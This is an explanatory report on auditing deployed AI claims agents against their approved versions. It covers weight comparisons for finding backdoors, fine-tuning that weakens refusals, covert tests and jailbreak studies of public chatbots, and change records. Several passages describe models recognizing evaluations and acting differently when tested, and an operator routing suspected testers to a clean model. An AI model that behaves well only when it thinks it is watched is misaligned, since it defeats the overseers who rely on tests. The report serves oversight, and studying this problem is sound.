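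The researchers then briefly trained each model and its control on blatant examples of the fault, letting only about 5% of the weights change. In all five pairs, the altered model picked up the fault faster, presumably because it had already learned some form of it. The comparison depends on the share of weights allowed to change, since neither model learns much if the share is too small and both learn easily if it is too large.

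At the insurer, the examiner could train copies of the approved model and the deployed model on examples of backdating and see which learns faster. This is a promising way to detect agents that backdate only under some unknown condition. But Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and the largest models they tested had 35 billion parameters, half as many as the insurer's.

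### Refusals can disappear by accident

If the deployed model refuses far less often than the approved one, the insurer may say that training the model on old letters caused the drop. Training can weaken safeguards by accident. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safeguards of two small models, although harmful training data weakened them more.

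The effect of harmless fine-tuning on refusals varies a great deal between models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned several versions of Llama 3 8B on 400 harmless conversations and then sent each 40 harmful requests. It scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful compliance. Fine-tuning raised one version's score from 0.09 to 0.83, but raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct only from 0.11 to 0.12.

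These two models had very different histories. The researchers had removed the refusals from the one that changed so much, then made it safer again with a small adapter. They suggest, but didn't test, that the harmless training overrode that adapter. The comparison therefore doesn't show that harmless training strips refusals from a normally trained model, but it does show that a model's behaviour before training may be a poor guide to how well its safeguards will last.

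The ordinary model was fragile in another way, as its score rose to 0.86 when harmful examples made up a fifth of the 400 conversations. If the insurer had mixed some backdated files into thousands of ordinary letters, most of its training data would still look innocent.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also greatly weaken a model's refusals if the data is carefully selected. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that process speech on harmless recordings, chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, raised the models' compliance with harmful requests from single-digit percentages to as much as 87%. So neither a loss of refusals nor harmless training data proves what the people who trained a model intended.

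The examiner can test the insurer's explanation by fine-tuning several fresh copies of the approved model on the same letters with the same settings. If the copies still refuse to backdate claims, the letters probably don't explain why the deployed model stopped refusing. The insurer's explanation is at least possible if the copies stop refusing too.

Knowing which refusals disappeared would also help show whether the change was deliberate. If the agents had become more willing to do many kinds of improper things, the change could fairly plausibly be a side effect. An agent that still refused to forge signatures or leak medical records, but readily backdated claims, would look more like the result of deliberate training.

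### What the auditor should compare

The audit mainly compares how the approved and deployed versions respond to the same private requests. Each improper request should be paired with a similar legitimate one. For example, one request might ask an agent to enter a false date of receipt, and the other to correct a date that a clerk mistyped. An agent that refuses both may not understand the task, and its refusals would make it look safer than it is.

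The test should reproduce the agent's real working conditions, including its claim files, tools, filters and routing. A model that refuses to backdate a claim when tested alone in a chat window may still enter the false date in the middle of a 30-step task. The examiner should read what the agent wrote and also check whether the date in the test file changed. If the agents can recognize an inspection, the examiner may also need to make some requests without the insurer's knowledge.

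The examiner needs to send many requests, and whoever judges the answers shouldn't know which version produced them. The examiner can then swap one component at a time to find where the change came from. The figures below are invented.

| Weights | System prompt | Refusals per 100 backdating requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Approved | 92 |
| Approved | Insurer's current prompt | 88 |
| Insurer's current weights | Approved | 14 |
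| Insurer's current weights | Insurer's current prompt | 11 |

Here the new prompt accounts for the loss of only three or four refusals and the new weights for 77 or 78, so the examiner could concentrate on the training. If the second row had shown 12 refusals instead of 88, the prompt alone would have been enough to remove most of the refusals.

The comparison should also include routine work. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares models with and without their refusals on a task that gave them nothing to refuse. The unaltered models made 10,800 decisions without refusing once, yet the altered models decided differently, with one becoming less confident and the other more confident. An examiner therefore could not predict which way the insurer's agents would shift, but a consistent difference in ordinary claims decisions would be a reason to look more closely.

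### How much access to demand

A regulator has good reasons to ask for more than the ability to chat with a model. In experiments by Egler and colleagues and by Lamerton and Roger, questioning alone caught almost none of the altered models, while the training data provided useful leads in both. Banerjee and Aarne also treat data audits and model audits as complementary, and recommend keeping records of which data a developer used and where it came from.

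An auditor with access to the weights can also look for backdoors by comparing them with the original model's weights. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this on models containing backdoors. Their best method translated the difference in weights into a ranked list of words, and a word that identified the backdoor was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. They could train a model so that this method missed the backdoor, but methods based on the model's outputs or activations still found it. A different kind of training fooled those methods but not the comparison of weights. An operator would therefore find it harder to fool an auditor who could use both kinds of method.

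In AuditBench, the best tools didn't need access to the weights, though they did need more control over the model's input than most chat windows allow. On the models that were hardest to audit, tools that read or changed the activations lowered the agent's success rate by about four percentage points, partly because misleading results distracted the agent. A better tool has since strengthened the case for access to the weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the activations to make the models more honest raised the agent's success rate from 42–44% to 83–91%. This test covered only models trained on written descriptions of their hidden behaviour, which were also easier to audit in AuditBench.

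The objections to wider access are mostly practical. The insurer's training examples may contain claimants' medical details, and a fine-tuned model can repeat passages from its training data, so handing over the weights could expose those details. If the model were secret, its developer would also worry about theft. The examiner can reduce these risks by working on the insurer's premises or running the tests in a trusted execution environment.

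A harder problem is that the insurer decides which training data to hand over, so it could supply 5,000 letters and leave out the backdated files. Repeating the training would help here too, because copies trained on the letters alone would probably still refuse where the deployed model does not.

Even the complete training data may look harmless. In the experiment by Egler and colleagues, one of the altered models had been trained on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. The lists contained no visible sign of harm, and the agent caught this model less often than any other. Repeating the training could show that such data changes the model's behaviour. The examiner could then ask who had produced the numbers and why the insurer was using them to train claims agents.

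## Covert tests of deployed systems

The insurer knew about every audit in the previous section, so it could prepare by restoring the approved model. In a covert test, a verifier sends a realistic request without the operator knowing that it comes from a verifier. This tests the system actually in use, with its current prompt, filters and routing, on a day the operator did not choose.

Covert testing also gives the verifier dated evidence that the operator can't alter. Suppose that on 22 April the regulator had covertly asked one of the insurer's agents to backdate a file, and had kept the reply. Restoring the original model on 19 September would not have changed that reply. The examiner couldn't tell from it why the agent complied, but would know which month's logs and training records to demand.

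### Paired testers and undercover purchases

Housing investigators have used covert tests for decades. In a paired test, two people who differ in race but have similar incomes and families ask the same landlord or broker about the same home, and each separately records the response. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos et al., 2013) reports the results of more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 US metropolitan areas. Landlords and brokers mentioned 11.4% fewer available homes to black renters than to equally qualified white renters, and 17% fewer to black buyers than to white buyers. Brokers rarely refused to meet anyone, so most testers would have noticed nothing wrong without their partner's record for comparison.

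One pair of visits proves little, because the landlord may have let the apartment between them. Over thousands of pairs, such chance events should affect both groups about equally. Auditors use the same design when they compare an operator's agents with a copy of the approved version.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, makes undercover purchases. For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), its investigators set up a fictitious company, joined two online marketplaces and bought 16 electronic parts of kinds used in military systems, none of which was genuine. Four of the orders used part numbers the investigators had invented, and sellers filled them anyway. An honest seller could not have filled those orders, just as an agent could not properly carry out a request to backdate a claim file.

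A covert test can also find a problem that nobody fixes. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screening covertly, and in 2015 it set up a process for dealing with security weaknesses. According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*, GAO later found that this process had not yet resolved any.

### Tests of public chatbots

Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, so outsiders can easily test one covertly. In November 2026, news outlets reported that investigators from the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) had obtained plans for attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the tests as covert. GAO chose the four most-used platforms and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing and two to one about the electrical grid. Each produced information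 that GAO considered usable for an attack in less than 12 hours.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, describes the method in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised based on the answers. They had decided in advance to end a test after 24 working hours without usable information. To judge the plans, they consulted specialists such as a bomb squad commander and visited some of the suggested locations.

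These tests didn't measure what the insurer's examiner needs to know. GAO triggered safeguards on every platform and got around them with common techniques. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured, so a persistent tester should expect some success even with an unaltered model. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran only one test on each platform and didn't disclose which platform gave which result. One test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

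A covert tester should expect replies like those the companies gave GAO. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that Google said GAO had tested earlier models and Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and counted three, under 1%, that fell short of its current policy. But GAO judged that the conversation as a whole had produced a usable plan. For the insurer's agents, the regulator should count the false dates that end up in the files, because one false entry is enough to backdate a claim even if 30 other messages are harmless.

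Two of the companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. A covert tester therefore needs to save its own copy of every exchange as it happens, with the time and account used, so that the developer can look for the exchange in its logs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, ran a larger test with CNN between 5 November and 11 December 2025, using the default free versions of the chatbots, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and took ten chatbots through 18 scenarios about planning violence. They based the scenarios on real kinds of attack and included clues to the user's motives, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

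Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that about 75% of the chatbots' responses gave practical help and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses.

Gizmodo described the findings as apparently limited in scope and statistical rigor. Cueto, in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, puts the total at 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot if the researchers divided them evenly. That sample is large enough to distinguish Perplexity from Claude, but not to rank two chatbots a few points apart. The test also had no earlier results for comparison, so it can't show whether any chatbot had changed.

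CCDH made such a comparison in 2025, testing GPT-5 after its release and the previous model on 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs (Kaun 2026, presentation for CCDH). Harmful responses rose from 43% to 53%, and responses that encouraged the user to continue rose from 9% to 99%. With that many prompts, the first increase could be due to chance, but the second could not. A regulator could similarly run a private set of prompts every month and look for sudden changes.

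A covert test can also check whether a company keeps a promise when the model's answers alone wouldn't show it. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child seemed to be in crisis. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that almost none of these notifications arrived when CCDH tested the system with simulated children. It also reports that 41% of the responses were harmful, and that this rose to 82% when testers used simple ways around the safeguards. CCDH says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Competitors also run such tests. Contractors for Meta reportedly used fake teenage accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*).

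### Reaching an agent inside a firm

The insurer's agents have no public sign-up page. They work on claims, invoices and messages from staff, so a covert request has to arrive as one of these.

The regulator could buy a policy under an invented name and file a claim. If the claimant asked the agent to backdate a late claim, the agent might refuse even if it readily cheats for the insurer, because backdating would cost the insurer money.

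A better test would give the insurer a reason to lie. The tester could send in the last required document shortly before the legal deadline for a decision. If the decision came late, the tester could compare the day it arrived with the date on the letter to check for backdating. Often the insurer would decide on time, and the test would produce no result.

A supplier cooperating with the test might send an invoice that asks the agents handling payments to enter it in last year's accounts instead of this year's. However, developers try to make agents distrust instructions in incoming documents, because attackers hide commands there. An agent could ignore the supplier for that reason and still obey a manager who asked for the same thing.

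A cooperating employee can make the most realistic request, because improper orders usually come from inside the firm. The employee could use the insurer's own messaging system to ask for a false date on a type of file the insurer actually uses. But the insurer might dismiss or sue the employee, or claim that the employee had caused the misconduct. A junior employee's request may also be a poor test of how the agents would respond to an executive, if the agents give more weight to senior staff.

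The law could instead require the insurer to give the regulator staff accounts. The regulator would then have steady access without asking an employee to take risks, but whoever creates the accounts at the insurer might warn colleagues. The regulator could reduce that risk by having an outside staffing company register several dozen invented employees, and by telling only one or two people at the insurer, who would be required to keep the secret.

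Whichever of these routes the regulator uses, it also has to establish that an AI agent handled the request, because a clerk might have typed the false date. The insurer's logs should settle this, but asking for them immediately would reveal the test.

### Legal authority and real records

Testers need legal protection because they deceive people, and US housing law provides some. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no vacant apartments, even though she had never intended to rent one.

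Courts can be less lenient toward someone who deceives an employer. In 1992, two reporters for the US broadcaster ABC used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled food. A jury awarded the company over $5.5 million. The courts reduced this to $2, but still held that the reporters had trespassed and breached their duty of loyalty. An employee who tested the insurer's agents without legal protection would be taking a similar risk.

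Financial regulators have used covert tests. In 2012, the UK's Financial Services Authority sent mystery shoppers (testers posing as customers) to ask six large firms for investment advice. In 231 tests, advisers gave unsuitable advice 11% of the time and gathered too little information to advise properly another 15% of the time.

An insurance regulator would probably need explicit authority to go further, since knowingly filing a false claim is ordinarily a crime. The law would have to cover invented policyholders, fictitious claims and any employee who helped. A developer or a hired auditor has no such public powers, but its contract with the operator could give it the right to run covert tests.

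The test also shouldn't harm anyone. If an agent agrees to backdate a real claimant's file, the regulator has helped to falsify that person's record. The regulator should use invented policyholders, return any payment, and correct the records once investigators no longer need them.

Before each round of tests, the regulator could give a court or another agency a sealed list of the planned requests and publish the list's hash. The insurer could later use the list to separate the test files from real ones. The list would also show that the regulator had not invented a test afterwards or left out tests that the agents passed.

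An agent might do more than refuse, as GPT-5.2 did when it sought help for the whistleblower in Rivasseau's experiment. A claims agent that reported an employee cooperating with the regulator to the compliance department would be behaving well, but the employee could get in trouble before the regulator explained the test. The regulator should have someone ready to step in.

### What the test should ask for

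The request should be plainly unlawful, easy to understand and something the approved version almost always refuses. For example, an employee might ask an agent to change the date of a decision from 3 May to 28 April because the insurer missed the deadline. The tester should make the request once, or perhaps repeat it once, as an impatient manager would.

Persuading the system at length would spoil the comparison, because the approved version might also comply. The insurer could also claim entrapment, a US criminal defence for people whom officials induced to commit a crime they weren't already inclined to commit. A plain request would give the insurer little basis for this claim.

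As in an open audit, the regulator should pair each improper request with a legitimate one and send both to a copy of the approved version. The regulator may have to guess some of the working conditions, because asking the insurer about them could reveal the test. If the insurer's agents complied much more often than the copy, the regulator could then formally demand the weights, prompts and routing rules.

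### How many tests are enough

Suppose the regulator makes 60 covert requests and the agents refuse every one. If the agents' true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 60 refusals in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. Dividing three by the number of tests is a quick way to get this figure.

A rate below 5% may still be too high. If managers asked for 2,000 false dates a year, up to 100 could go through. To show that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence, the regulator would need 299 tests without a failure.

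The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests that matter. If the insurer had retrained only 40 of its 2,000 agents (2%), the regulator would have about a 70% chance of reaching at least one of them in 60 random tests (1 − 0.98^60). The table gives the figures for other shares.

| Share of agents altered | Chance that 60 random tests reach at least one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
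|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |

An altered agent may comply only under certain conditions, so a test that reaches one can still miss the change. Suppose 2% of the agents are altered and each backdates files only for managers in one department, who account for a quarter of the test requests. Only 0.5% of the tests would then expose the change, so the regulator would need 598 tests instead of 149.

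A whistleblower could greatly reduce the number of requests needed by telling the regulator which department to look at, so that it could send all its requests there. But sixty requests sent through one convenient account might all go to the same few agents and reveal little about the other 1,900 or more.

The insurer in the running example retrained all its agents, which makes the change much easier to detect. In the previous section's invented figures, the approved model complied with 8 of 100 backdating requests, and the insurer's system, with its new weights and prompt, complied with 89. At sixty tests a year, the regulator would run about one every six days. It could investigate whenever three in a row produced a false date, which would happen by chance in only about 3% of years if the agents were unaltered. After the change on 10 March, there would be a 70% chance that the first three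 tests all produced false dates, so the regulator would probably have known about the change by the end of the month.

### When the operator recognizes the tester

Covert tests fail if the operator can identify the testers. Uber used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to enforce rules against its ride-hailing service. Isaac (2017), in *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide*, reported that staff looked for people who often opened the app near government offices, checked whether payment cards were linked to a police credit union, searched social media, and looked up the cheap phones that officials bought for undercover work.

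Once Uber had tagged an official, the app could show that person cars that didn't exist, or no cars at all. The city of Portland, Oregon, later investigated and found that in two weeks of December 2014 Uber had tagged 17 accounts and denied 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. The officers could tell that they weren't getting rides, but not that other customers saw a different app. The program became public because current and former employees told Isaac about it.

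The insurer could look for similar clues, such as several policies bought with one card, or new employees who ask about dates but never attend a meeting. It could then use one routing rule to send every suspected tester to the approved model. To make testers harder to spot, the regulator should vary the names, payment methods, times and types of request, and have test accounts do plenty of ordinary work.

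The model itself may also recognize a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a lot since then, so regulators should assume that newer ones are better at recognizing tests.

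A model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model said it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. An agent could therefore refuse to backdate a test file but agree to backdate a real one, even if the insurer had never tried to identify testers. It could also backdate the test file and refuse to backdate the real one, because a model may treat changing a fictional file as harmless.

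Covert requests are harder to recognize if the regulator bases them on real files and messages, with the names changed. Before sending them, the regulator can mix them with genuine requests and ask the approved model, and people who know the insurer's work, to pick out the tests. If they do no better than guessing, the tests will probably be hard for the insurer's agents to identify too. If the regulator later obtains the agents' stated reasoning, it may also show whether they treated any request as a possible test.

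To check whether the insurer recognizes testers, the regulator can send some requests openly and very similar ones covertly. Suppose the agents refused all 30 open requests but complied with 12 of the 30 covert ones. If the agents treated both kinds alike, a split this lopsided would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. The regulator wouldn't know whether the model or a routing rule was responsible, but it would have good grounds to demand the routing records.

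A perfect result on the covert tests can also be a warning sign. If the approved model complies with 8% of backdating requests, it has only a 0.7% chance of refusing 60 in a row. The insurer might have strengthened its safeguards, or the agents might have recognized the tests. The regulator could rewrite its requests and send them by a different route to see whether the refusals continue.

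## The operator's own change records

If covert tests led the regulator to suspect that something had changed in early March, it could next demand the insurer's change records. A change record lists who changed a system, when and why they changed it, what approval they had, and what tests were run beforehand. It can help show whether a change was deliberate, because somebody at the insurer had to write down a reason. However, the insurer produces this evidence about itself.

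### How a controlled change works

Banks, drug makers and other regulated firms generally don't let an engineer change an important system alone. The details vary, but a change usually goes through seven steps.

1. **Request.** Someone writes down what should change and why, before anyone builds it.
2. **Risk rating.** Correcting a typo on a help page is low-risk. A change that could affect what an agent refuses is high-risk, so it needs more tests and a more senior approver.
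3. **Build.** An engineer makes the change on a copy, without access to the live system.
4. **Testing.** Testers compare the results with a pass mark that they set beforehand.
5. **Approval.** Someone who didn't build the change, and has the authority to reject it, decides whether it goes ahead.
6. **Release.** Another person, or a program, installs exactly the file that the approver saw.
7. **Logging.** The system itself records the time, the file and the people involved. Staff can't edit the entry, so they correct mistakes by adding another.

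Separation of duties, which means dividing work among several people, catches mistakes as well as fraud. In 2012 a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital copied new code to seven of its eight servers and missed the last one. When trading opened on 1 August, old code on that server sent many unwanted orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that no second technician had reviewed the installation and that no written procedure required such a review. Comparing the hashes of the files on the eight servers would have revealed the mistake.

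Software can enforce many of these steps, for example by refusing to install a file that a second person hasn't approved. But administrators can usually override such a block, and most firms have an emergency process that lets staff fix a fault first and do the paperwork later. An examiner should therefore ask early for a list of overrides and emergency changes.

### The record the insurer should have made

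An honest record of the March fine-tuning might look like this. The details are invented, and the refusal figures match the earlier example of swapping one component at a time.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 24 February, from the head of claims operations |
| Purpose | Make agents enter any date a manager gives them, including on late claims |
| Risk rating | High, because the change affects refusals |
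| Builders | Two named engineers with no access to the live system |
| Old weights | Root hash, matching the developer's signed manifest |
| Training data | 5,200 examples (5,000 past letters and 200 backdated claim files), with the hash of the set, its location and the name of the person who chose it |
| Training method | Software version, settings and random seed |
| New weights | Root hash |
| Other components | System prompt, filters, tools and routing unchanged, with their hashes |
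| Refusal test | Agents refused 92 of 100 backdating requests before and 14 after; pass mark 90 |
| Legitimate requests | Agents completed 96 of 100 proper date corrections before and 97 after |
| Approver | Chief risk officer, 9 March, with written reasons for accepting a failed test |
| Release | 10 March, 2:10 a.m., log entry 412; hash of the loaded file matches the new weights |
| Rollback plan | Old weights kept on separate storage; the duty manager can restore them within 30 minutes |

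The training data and refusal test entries matter more here than they would for ordinary software, where an approver can read the changed code. Without these entries, the approver would have no way to judge the weights they were approving.

An insurer that intended to falsify claims would be unlikely to write such a record. If it wrote no record, the weights would still have a new hash, and the examiner could ask why no record explained it. If it gave the purpose as "improve the tone of letters", it would still have to record the hash of the training data. If it then gave the examiner the 5,000 letters but left out the backdated files, the hash of what it handed over wouldn't match the one in the record.

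The insurer could also invent a passing test result. The record identifies both sets of weights, so an examiner who obtained them could rerun the test. If the insurer had deleted the new weights, the examiner could try to recreate them from the training data and settings, although small differences in hardware might prevent an exact match. The insurer could also easily leave out the refusal test unless a regulator made it a required entry.

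### What regulators demand of a fine-tuning

Several sets of US rules already govern changes to models, software or records. None was written for an insurer's claims agents, and they would treat the March fine-tuning very differently from one another.

| Regime | Would it cover fine-tuning an agent? | Must the firm record the change? | Who outside the firm could see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank guidance SR 11-7 (2011 to April 2026) | Yes, if the agent counted as a model | Expected, though the guidance was not formally binding | Bank examiners |
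| Bank guidance SR 26-2 (since April 2026) | No | No | Bank examiners, under their general powers |
| Change control plans for medical devices | Yes, if the AI is part of a device | Yes | The regulator approves the plan and can inspect the records |
| Audit-trail rule for drug makers | Partly; it mainly covers the records that a system keeps | Yes, for changes to those records and to system documents | Inspectors, who can take copies |
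| Financial controls at listed companies | Only if the agent affects the accounts | In practice, yes | The outside auditor |

**Banks.** For 15 years, SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on the models that banks use to estimate risks and prices. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. Under the guidance, only approved people should be able to change a model's code, and banks should log every change so auditors could check it. These controls would suit the insurer's case well.

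On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that, for the models it does cover, the guidance drops the detailed passage on verifying code, puts less weight on the independence of the people who validate models, and no longer lists tasks for internal auditors. Under the guidance, banks should document, justify and evaluate any adjustments they make to a supplier's model. A record of fine-tuning should cover the same things, but because of the exclusion the guidance doesn't apply to AI agents.

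SR 26-2 also states that failing to follow it will not lead to criticism from supervisors. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), from the agency that insures bank deposits, says more cautiously that non-compliance "alone" will not. The agencies can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management, and they expect a bank's general risk management to guide its controls over excluded systems. They could therefore act against a bank that retrained agents to falsify records, but SR 26-2 wouldn't have required the bank to keep a record of the retraining.

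The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove rules that didn't fit language models but took a risk by not replacing them. It also warns banks not to read too much into the word "guidance", since GAO had concluded that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule. The article predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who is accountable for them.

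OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April that the agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Almost three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 13 November, contains no such request. Two bulletin numbers are missing from the list, but both date from April or earlier, well before CRA's paper. Another agency could have published the request separately, but the three agencies had planned to issue it together, so it had probably not appeared by mid-November.

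On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" document an agent's purpose, data access and permitted actions, and reassess its risk, before deployment and after a material change. The bank may also report significant changes internally. The OCC suggests rating risk by what an agent can do rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts text. By that standard, an agent's ability to edit a closed claim file would matter more than the size of its model.

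None of this is compulsory. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that AI now comes up in routine bank examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and document lists that examiners may use.

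The insurer would answer to state insurance regulators rather than bank regulators. Their national association adopted a model bulletin in 2023 that describes the written programme insurers should keep for governing AI and the documents an examiner may request. The bulletin applies only in states that have adopted it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure designed for medical devices whose models keep changing. A maker normally needs new authorization for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress let makers submit a predetermined change control plan instead. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without seeking new authorization.

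The FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI recommends that makers write a plan that describes the changes they intend to make, explains how they will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests may need a new submission.

Under a similar plan, the insurance regulator could have let the insurer retrain its agents on past letters as long as they still refused at least 90 of 100 backdating requests. The March version refused only 14, so releasing it would have broken the plan. The insurer couldn't easily claim that it had never thought to test refusals, because the plan would have required the test. But the FDA relies on the maker to follow the plan and keep accurate records for inspectors, and doesn't watch each retraining as it happens. A rule for AI agents would also have to treat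 an operator that retrains a model as its manufacturer.

The FDA's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires drug makers to keep a secure, computer-generated audit trail. The trail must record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and changes must not hide earlier information. Inspectors must be able to review and copy the trail. Firms must also validate their systems and track revisions to the documents that describe how those systems work.

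A rule like this would help the examiner mainly by exposing backdating. Suppose an agent changed the date of a decision from 3 May to 28 April. The claims database would have to keep both dates and the time of the edit. If the agent entered 28 April from the start, the trail would show that it made the entry on 3 May. The examiner could search for gaps between decision dates and entry dates without knowing anything about the model. Some gaps have innocent causes, such as post that arrived over a holiday weekend, but a cluster of gaps with decision dates just inside the legal deadline would be hard to explain.

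Part 11 is less strict in practice than it looks. In 2003 the FDA said it would not normally enforce some of Part 11's requirements, including the one for audit trails, while it reconsidered the rule. The agency continued to enforce older drug regulations, which require complete laboratory data and limit who can change production records.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies listed in the US to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Auditors typically check who can change financial software, who approves the changes and whether anyone tests them.

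US auditing standards allow a shortcut called benchmarking. An auditor who has tested an automated control once can rely on that result in later years if the company controls program changes well and the auditor confirms that the program hasn't changed since the test. An approved AI model could serve as a benchmark in the same way, with a hash to confirm that its weights haven't changed.

The law covers only what affects the accounts. Claims are an insurer's largest expense, so the law would probably cover agents that decide how much to pay. Backdating a letter to hide a missed deadline might not change any figure in the accounts, in which case the auditor would have little reason to look at it.

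### When firms falsify the records

Some of the best evidence on whether such records work comes from drug regulation, because the FDA has inspected them for decades. At Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, laboratory staff altered test results to make failing drugs appear to pass. Earlier FDA inspections, which looked mainly at paper records, missed this. In 2005 investigators examined the electronic data and found results that contradicted the paper records. They also criticized the company's quality staff for not reviewing the computer's audit trails. Able recalled its products and went bankrupt that year.

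The trail at Able contained useful evidence that nobody had looked at. An AI operator could easily have the same problem. A log of every change to 2,000 agents would be long and dull, and staff whose job is to approve changes quickly would have little reason to read it.

Ranbaxy, a large Indian drug maker, pleaded guilty in 2013 to US charges that included making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. It admitted giving the FDA wrong dates for stability tests, which check whether a drug stays usable over time. Staff had run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, instead of months apart. A former Ranbaxy executive had alerted the FDA years earlier.

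FDA warning letters to other firms describe staff switching off audit trails and sharing administrator passwords that let analysts delete results. Investigators in these cases often couldn't recover the missing data, but they didn't have to, because the lack of a reliable trail can itself be a violation. An AI regulator with a similar rule could penalize the insurer for having no record of the March change, even without establishing what the change was for.

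Evidence from corporate accounting is less encouraging. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. The rest had either missed them or left them out of their yearly assessments. An insurer's own statement that it controls changes to its agents probably deserves similar caution.

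Enforcement cases are also a biased sample, since they include only firms that got caught. The Able and Ranbaxy cases show that altered records can come to light and that several employees may go along with altering them, but not how many false records were never found.

### The Grok prompt change

A change to an AI system can bypass a company's controls and still become obvious within hours. On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

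The next day xAI said that someone had modified Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text was an instruction to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company already required a review of prompt changes, but it said this process had been "circumvented". It didn't publicly name the person responsible.

This was the second such incident in three months. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval.

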